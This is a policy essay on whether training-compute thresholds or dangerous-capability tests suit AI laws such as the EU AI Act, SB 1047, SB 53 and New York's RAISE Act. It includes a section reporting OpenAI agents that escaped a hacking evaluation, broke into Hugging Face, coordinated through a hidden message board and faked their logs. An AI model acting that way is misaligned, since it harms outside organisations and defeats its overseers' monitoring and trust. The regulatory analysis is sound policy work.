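The calculation assumes that efficiency gains help small training runs as much as large ones, but many new techniques seem to work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. The technique might save about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but three-quarters in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

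Researchers have changed their minds about how much the gains from algorithmic progress depend on scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found little sign that progress had changed the exponents in the scaling law, which would make gains depend on scale. They acknowledged the possibility but did not have enough data to test it, and treated the effect as negligible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, estimating that developers using the most compute had gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers had gained much less, at a pace closer to that of hardware improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the newer evidence conclusive.

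The answer affects how long compute can remain useful to regulators. *The Closing Window* warns that, if progress continues, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A rough calculation shows how soon something similar could happen at a constant sixfold gain. One A100 chip running for a year at its full rated speed performs about 10²² FLOP. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at first would come within its reach after

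ln(10,000) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 5 years

If the gains are much smaller at small scale, the wait would be longer, possibly by many years. The calculation also leaves out the need to fit the model and its training onto one chip. A sixfold gain among leading developers is therefore better evidence of what their rivals can soon do than of what a hobbyist can do.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures for recent models are outside estimates. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed the same on social media. McCandlish also clarified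 that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

The disclosure surprised people who follow AI compute closely. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 models, which had been 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, some of the best models of 2026 would have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

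Nobody can use the disclosure to calculate how fast efficiency is improving, because Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how it counted. Totals of 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ would both fit the statement. If Anthropic trained a smaller model on text written by a larger one, for example, the total would depend on whether it counted the compute used to write that text.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of much smaller models, gives more detail, including the compute for each stage of training and the method behind the figures. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The total for the larger of its two main models is about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developers had instead assumed that the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, the total would have been lower by a factor of 2.2. The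 two figures therefore cannot both be within the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows.

A low total for one model also does not mean that a company needs little compute to make it. Developers run many experiments to find good algorithms, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts research and development at the bulk of AI companies' compute spending. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

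(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the compute for experiments would speed up progress by about 37%, even with no extra researchers. A competitor who learned Anthropic's methods could skip most of those experiments and train a similar model with roughly the compute used in the final run. The compute total for a single model is therefore a better measure of the resources needed to copy it than of those needed to develop it.

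### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws that first justified compute thresholds describe pretraining, but developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Data from OpenAI show how far ability can rise with little change in pretraining. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the company's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. The figures give each model's loss, or prediction error, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, measured before reinforcement learning. The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026.

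Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which could distort the comparison. But the flat trend fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, in which the best score on Epoch's capability index grew about 90% faster from April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

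Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning can even put a model with a worse pretraining loss ahead of one with a better loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, had a better pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149.

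Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a total that includes it should track ability better than pretraining compute alone. The European Commission counts it for this reason. However, the total's relation to ability is less well understood, because researchers established the scaling laws for pretraining and not for a combined total, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. The same 10²⁴ FLOP could have different effects in the two stages, and the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on which tasks the developer chose and how well it scored the answers.

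The mismatch has recently reversed. Since early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than before, but improvement in measured general capability has not sped up to match. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. This is still a hypothesis, but it would mean that part of a model's ability shows only when it can produce those extra tokens.

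### Computation at the time of use

A developer or user can also spend compute after training, which is called inference compute. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A user can also run the same model many times and keep the best result. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance of success per attempt, 100 independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. This helps only if the user can recognise a correct answer, which is often easy in hacking because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. The true gain is usually smaller because real attempts are not fully independent, and a model may fail every time for the same reason.

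Inference compute can partly replace training compute. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of about 10. If the tradeoff works equally well in reverse, the hundredfold cut in training compute in Ansari's example would mean using 10 to 100 times more inference compute for each answer.

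That would be expensive for a company serving millions of customers, but perhaps not for an attacker who needs one good answer. Training compute may therefore be a better guide to what a model can do cheaply for everyone than to the most it can do for a determined user. A model can also become more capable after release if someone gives it better tools or a larger inference budget, even though its training compute stays the same.

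### Distillation and better data

In distillation, a small model learns from a stronger model that took far more compute to develop. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of efficiency gains because the compute in such a model's final training run may not explain its capability. Their sixfold figure therefore applies to developers who do not distil, and a developer with access to a stronger model's outputs might need even less compute.

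When a model is trained on a stronger model's outputs, regulators could count the compute used to produce those outputs, as the European Commission generally does for synthetic training data. This works if the developer made the data itself, but it is harder if the stronger model belongs to another company that does not publish its compute figures.

A compute threshold may also overestimate what a model can do. Developers often train a small model for longer than scaling laws recommend, a practice known as overtraining, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once millions of people use it. The resulting model is less capable than a larger one could have been with the same compute.

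Cleaner training data, like better algorithms, lets developers get a more capable model from the same amount of compute, because repeated or irrelevant text uses compute without teaching the model much. Unlike distillation, data quality is hard for a regulator to adjust for, since the formula of six operations per parameter per token gives the same result whether the text is useful or not.

### General ability and dangerous ability

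Most evidence linking compute to ability concerns general ability, averaged over many benchmarks. A law aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on compute predicting a few specific skills, which is harder. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability score predicted results fairly well on most benchmarks with enough data, but some developers' models didn't fit the pattern. Several Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Two models with the same compute and the same general score could easily differ just as much at finding security flaws.

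In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to predict how well models would perform as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a measure of general ability. Apollo Research's summary of the study, which has the same title, presents forecasts for three benchmarks, including Cybench, a test of hacking skill. These forecasts are based on a model's release date rather than its training compute. Release date has an advantage as a predictor because it reflects improvements in algorithms as well as growth in compute. However, a legal threshold based on release date would eventually cover every new model.

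The forecasters also had to make separate predictions for low and high elicitation, meaning how much work people put into a model's prompts and tools to get the best performance. A model with a fixed training total can therefore have more than one plausible hacking score. This uncertainty affects general benchmarks too, but it matters more for dangerous abilities, because a serious attacker will probably put in more effort than an ordinary user.

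Danger also depends on choices that compute does not measure. Cohere points out that these include what the training data contain, the model's safety training, and where people use it. A developer could leave most material on dangerous viruses out of the training data and still use almost the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an even cruder proxy for large-scale risk than for capability. But they note that general ability should better predict the harm from ordinary failures, because more capable models tend to have more users who rely on them heavily.

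Compute is least informative for specialised models. Scaling laws for text describe how well a model predicts ordinary language and give little indication of what a model trained on DNA or protein sequences could do. Such a model might be useless for writing an email but still help an expert design a harmful biological agent. It could also be much smaller than a leading language model. The revoked US executive order partly allowed for this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. A lower threshold covers more of these models, but it can't distinguish a model that designs useful enzymes from one that could help make a toxin more potent, because both may need the same amount of compute.

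## What have compute thresholds in law caught and missed?

Laws have mostly set compute thresholds at 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States. The American threshold now misses some of the most capable models. California's law did not apply in its best-known test, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, but probably not because of its compute threshold. The law requires reports mainly of incidents that injure people or cause enormous damage, and the break-in is not known to have done either.

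| Rule | Compute threshold | Other size test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological data) | None | Report training and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training cost over $100 million | Safety plan, annual audits, ability to shut the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
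| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The first American threshold

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which at full speed could reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule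 to collect these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule was final.

No model released while the order was in force was known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies may still have filed some reports under the general threshold, since they had to disclose planned or ongoing training runs.

The lower threshold for biological data did cover released models. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. That is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one. The company used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein. Before training the version it released openly, it removed data on dangerous viruses and toxins, a precaution that the compute figure does not reflect.

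### The European presumption

The EU AI Act uses training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. The Act's stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

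The developer of a designated model must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The Commission's guidelines add two more compute tests. A model normally counts as general-purpose, and so falls under the Act's lighter duties, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies that fine-tune a large model would use nearly that much, even if they removed its safety training, because removing it usually takes very little compute.

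### Where the numbers came from

Lawmakers seem to have based both numbers on the models that existed in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP that December, the Commission explained that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The executive order includes no explanation for its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but this was about five times the estimate for GPT-4, so the order exempted every model then on the market and covered the next generation.

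Researchers had not found that danger begins at either compute threshold. The alcohol limit of 0.08 also involved a political choice, but legislators could look up the crash risk at 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 and decide how much risk to accept. No comparable measurements of risk at different levels of compute existed in 2023, and none exist now.

The lack of a curve matters less if the aim is to cover the leading models, whatever they can do. The European definition of systemic risk refers to the most advanced models, and California's law refers to the "frontier". But a threshold meant to track the leading models has to move with them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If efficiency has improved sixfold a year since then, a developer could now match it with about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, 1/400 of the European threshold. Even if efficiency had only doubled each year, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. Models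 as capable as GPT-4, the model EU negotiators had in mind, can therefore easily fall outside the presumption. This is a failure if GPT-4 was dangerous in itself, but not if the law is only meant to cover the most advanced models.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a 2024 bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed much heavier duties than the executive order. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that developers would have had to determine whether their models could lead to mass death or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down. A California State Assembly committee analysis called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. It noted that the bill did not create a licensing system or ban models above a certain amount of compute.

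The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered some fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute thresholds, so the legislature would not have needed to pass a new law for every update.

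The cost test would have weakened the bill over time. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40% of its rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computation fell by a third, the same run would cost about $93 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The bill also raised the dollar amounts with inflation. Meanwhile, better algorithms would have made each year's new models more capable for the same amount of compute.

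Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The criticism was fair, but a year later he signed a law that used the same threshold.

### SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

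Wiener's second bill drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts. A California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. Late changes raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

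The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must count compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. The bill does not mention compute used to generate training data. The European Commission generally counts that compute, so the same model could have a lower total in California than in Europe.

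Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They must assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk, publish a summary of the assessment when they release the model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using such models internally.

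The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers above the revenue line. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no such penalty. Revenue is a fairly good measure of who can afford to comply, but not of danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train one of the largest models and still have only the lighter duties.

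Whistleblower protection is broader, covering safety employees of a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those below 10²⁶ FLOP. Misjudging a model matters less here, because the company only has to avoid silencing or punishing the employee.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, which would have closed a known gap in compute thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours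 according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared with California's normal deadline of 15 days.

### Which models fall on each side

A threshold ten times higher covers far fewer models. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models were thought to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, including some from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other major developers to pass that level soon.

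Anthropic used less training compute than expected. It trained some Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If its totals follow SB 53's counting rules, these do not count as frontier models under the law. Anthropic might still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. If the law's purpose is to cover the most advanced models, the threshold clearly missed the ones that advanced the frontier.

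Compute thresholds can also miss models with poor safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safety rules than similar American models. Even a perfect measure of capability would miss this risk, because poor safeguards can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable.

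California's legislature expected SB 53's definition to need updating. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public comments on the definitions. The legislature would have to pass any change. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three, so the department may be reluctant to recommend a more accurate measure that is harder to use.

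### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models, which were supposed to have no internet access, were apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own models.

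According to Mission Local, investigators from the research organisation METR later found that about 1,200 agents had used a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a state assembly committee hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His words do not show whether he meant the law's compute threshold or another part of it. The law requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", and the definition of that term is enough to explain most of why the hack did not qualify.

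| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury | Control was lost, but with no known death or injury |
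| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category does not require harm, but it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED and Mission Local describe the law as excluding incidents during evaluations. In the text, the exclusion applies only to this fourth category, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring out the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion seems unlikely to cover the agents' faking of their logs.

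A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI should have reported the incident. The company could answer that the deception arose from an evaluation for which it had deliberately removed the safeguards, or that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials may not have considered the faked logs, because METR's report came out in late August, after the hearing.

The compute threshold could have been another reason. KQED identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another as a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Neither has a published compute total, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are frontier models under the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee, said at the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If she meant the compute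 threshold, her claim that no company had met it conflicts with the estimates that the Carnegie Endowment reported. A lower compute threshold would still not have brought the break-in under the first three categories.

Internal use was not the obstacle either. The law requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved internal use, so it must cover such incidents. However, developers must publish safety information only once they release a model to others, so that duty did not yet apply to the unreleased model.

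A drink-driving conviction does not require a crash, but under most of SB 53's definition, developers have to report a loss of control only after someone has died or been injured. This is a strange choice for a law meant to give the state early warning. A report is also a much milder consequence than a conviction, so false alarms from earlier reporting would have done little harm.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for a stolen password or a routine data breach, but much less reasonable when hundreds of agents attack another company without their developer's knowledge. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover incidents later disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, in which their models had gained access to other organisations'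 systems.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the type of incident, because the bill required developers to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request, even if nobody had been hurt. But the bill also had a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and the cost test, so his claim depends on how much compute the models used.

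In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). But a lawsuit comes after the event and depends on the state finding out about it. The public found out about this hack because the two companies chose to disclose it.

### What California might change

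*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would probably have covered the break-in without requiring any injury. It would still apply only to frontier models, so the same attack by a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain outside the law.

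Newsom ordered a wider review in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents defeating companies' security protocols and to apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations:

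- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.
- Independent organisations should test models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers should report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

The shutdown power got the most attention and made the headline of Johnson (2026), *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The first recommendation, baseline standards for all developers, matters more for the scope of the law. These standards would cover the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP, and DeepSeek's models if the state could enforce its rules against a foreign company. They would also cover a small company that adapts an open model to answer customers' questions.

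Covering everyone removes the misses but causes many more false alarms. That is acceptable if the baseline duties are light, such as telling the state when a model attacks someone. Independent testing at every stage would be a heavy burden for a small company with a harmless model. The governor's announcement also refers to independent oversight for "powerful AI models", which suggests that some cutoff would remain for the most expensive duties, but it gives no compute figure.

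These recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation once he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Should the American threshold be 10²⁵?

A more modest change would be to lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed covering models that large developers train with 10²⁵ FLOP or more. This would match the European threshold and would probably cover many of Anthropic's own models that fall below 10²⁶ FLOP. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that the change would burden smaller developers.

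At the same rough prices as before, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Many start-ups and some universities with outside funding could afford the smaller run, and it will get cheaper. Sacks's objection would therefore be strong against a rule that used 10²⁵ FLOP alone.

This objection is much weaker against a rule limited to large developers. If lawmakers kept SB 53's revenue test of $500 million, a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would have none of the heavier duties. For a company above that line, writing a safety report on a few more models should be a small expense. Smaller companies could still be affected if, for instance, lawmakers later lowered the revenue test or large customers began to demand the same safety reports from every supplier.

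The revenue test also limits what the change would achieve. A small developer with unusually good algorithms could build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, or use more compute but have little revenue, and in either case the heavier duties would not apply. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed".

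A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also need updating soon. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would be as outdated in about 15 months as 10²⁶ FLOP is now. California also took about 15 months to go from the veto of SB 1047 to having SB 53 in force.

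## Can a test of dangerous capability serve as the legal trigger?

A capability trigger measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, and it doesn't have to be revised every time algorithms improve. But today's tests would be fairly weak evidence in a legal dispute. Researchers know little about how well the scores predict real harm, and the best models now pass many of the tests that used to tell models apart. In November 2026, Anthropic and METR gave different answers about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds.

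### From a named ability to a safeguard

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how a capability trigger works from start to finish. The company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, names dangerous abilities and defines High and Critical levels for them. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

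Testers next choose tests that bear on this definition, such as hacking tasks that a computer can mark. They then try to get the best performance out of the model, because an attacker would do the same. They give it tools, let it try repeatedly, and correct for questions it refuses to answer. Finally, they compare the results with the definition. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

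OpenAI still released the model after it reached that level, but the trigger changed the conditions of release, as a compute threshold usually does. OpenAI strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. The company says monitors also read the model's reasoning whenever it works as an agent, including during training and testing, and alert security staff who can interrupt the model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally had a stricter rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the first version matched each capability level with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A later version allowed the company to release a model that was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or one that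 had passed a threshold if the company had applied the ASL-3 safeguards and checked that the model did not need stronger ones.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts more weight on Risk Reports, in which the company makes its case about how dangerous its models are, and outside experts review that case. Notes on the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are now in an appendix. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework still uses preset thresholds, called critical capability levels.

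These policies are voluntary, but GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so in a sense California already enforces capability triggers. Each developer still writes its own trigger, which is a bit like fining drivers for exceeding alcohol limits they chose themselves.

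### The case for aiming at the ability itself

The main advantage of a capability trigger is that its definition does not depend on how the developer built the model. If better algorithms let a small company match Astra's hacking ability with a hundredth of the compute, OpenAI's definition of Critical would still cover the new model. It would also cover a small model distilled from Astra, or an old model that became dangerous when someone gave it better tools, provided someone retested it. The developer of a huge model with no dangerous ability would have no extra duties. Developers can also match safeguards to the danger. For example, a company worried about biological weapons can filter questions about viruses without restricting help with code.

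Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but it has fewer links to go wrong than compute. In the earlier example, three links with a correlation of 0.8 each left compute and risk correlated at about 0.51. A perfect test of ability would leave only the last link, from ability to risk, at 0.8. If the test's scores correlate with true ability at r, its correlation with risk is

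0.8 × r

This is higher than the figure for compute whenever r is above 0.64. A capability test can therefore be quite inaccurate and still be a better guide than compute. The numbers are invented, but the argument does not depend much on them.

### When a company cannot rule the ability out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, meaning tighter security for the model's weights and filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model was past the threshold. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes similar decisions at other companies:

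| Model | Worrying ability | Basis for the extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons of mass destruction | Better performance on related tests, with the risk neither shown nor ruled out |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Biological weapons | OpenAI could not rule the risk out |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons of mass destruction | Google DeepMind judged the model's technical knowledge high enough for caution |

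The burden of proof makes a large difference because absence is much harder to show than presence. One clear success is enough to show that a model can do something. Suppose instead that the model fails a task in all 30 independent attempts. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% would still do this about one time in twenty, since 0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05. In general, after n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is

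1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Testers need about 300 failures to bring that limit down to 1%. Even a 1% success rate may be too high if a determined attacker can run the model hundreds of times. The formula also assumes that the testers elicited the model's best performance, which they cannot confirm from repeated failures.

A rule that applies unless the developer can rule out a dangerous ability will therefore cover many harmless models. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic bore most of the burden, though the filters also inconvenienced some biologists by blocking legitimate questions. That seems reasonable, but a company that adopts such caution voluntarily may be less willing to accept it when a regulator requires it.

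### What should the tests predict?

Like the roadside tests, many dangerous-capability evaluations only indirectly measure what they are meant to detect. They should be validated against real-world uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Since nobody can ethically test this with a real weapon, researchers use written plans or harmless laboratory work instead.

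Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a small trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored about 63%. This is strong evidence that the model helped participants write better plans.

Laboratory results were much less dramatic. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory work resembling steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group (roughly five), far too few to reveal a moderate effect. In cell culture, one of the individual tasks, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, but this difference could also be due to chance.

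The trials differed in their participants, models and tasks, so they don't show exactly how much of a written plan's benefit is lost in the laboratory. But they do show that a regulator can't assume a high score on a written test means a similar gain in practice. Both trials are also old by the standards of AI, and a weak result for models from mid-2025 gives little reassurance about models from late 2026.

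A newer randomised pilot measured uplift in AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus group reached after eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

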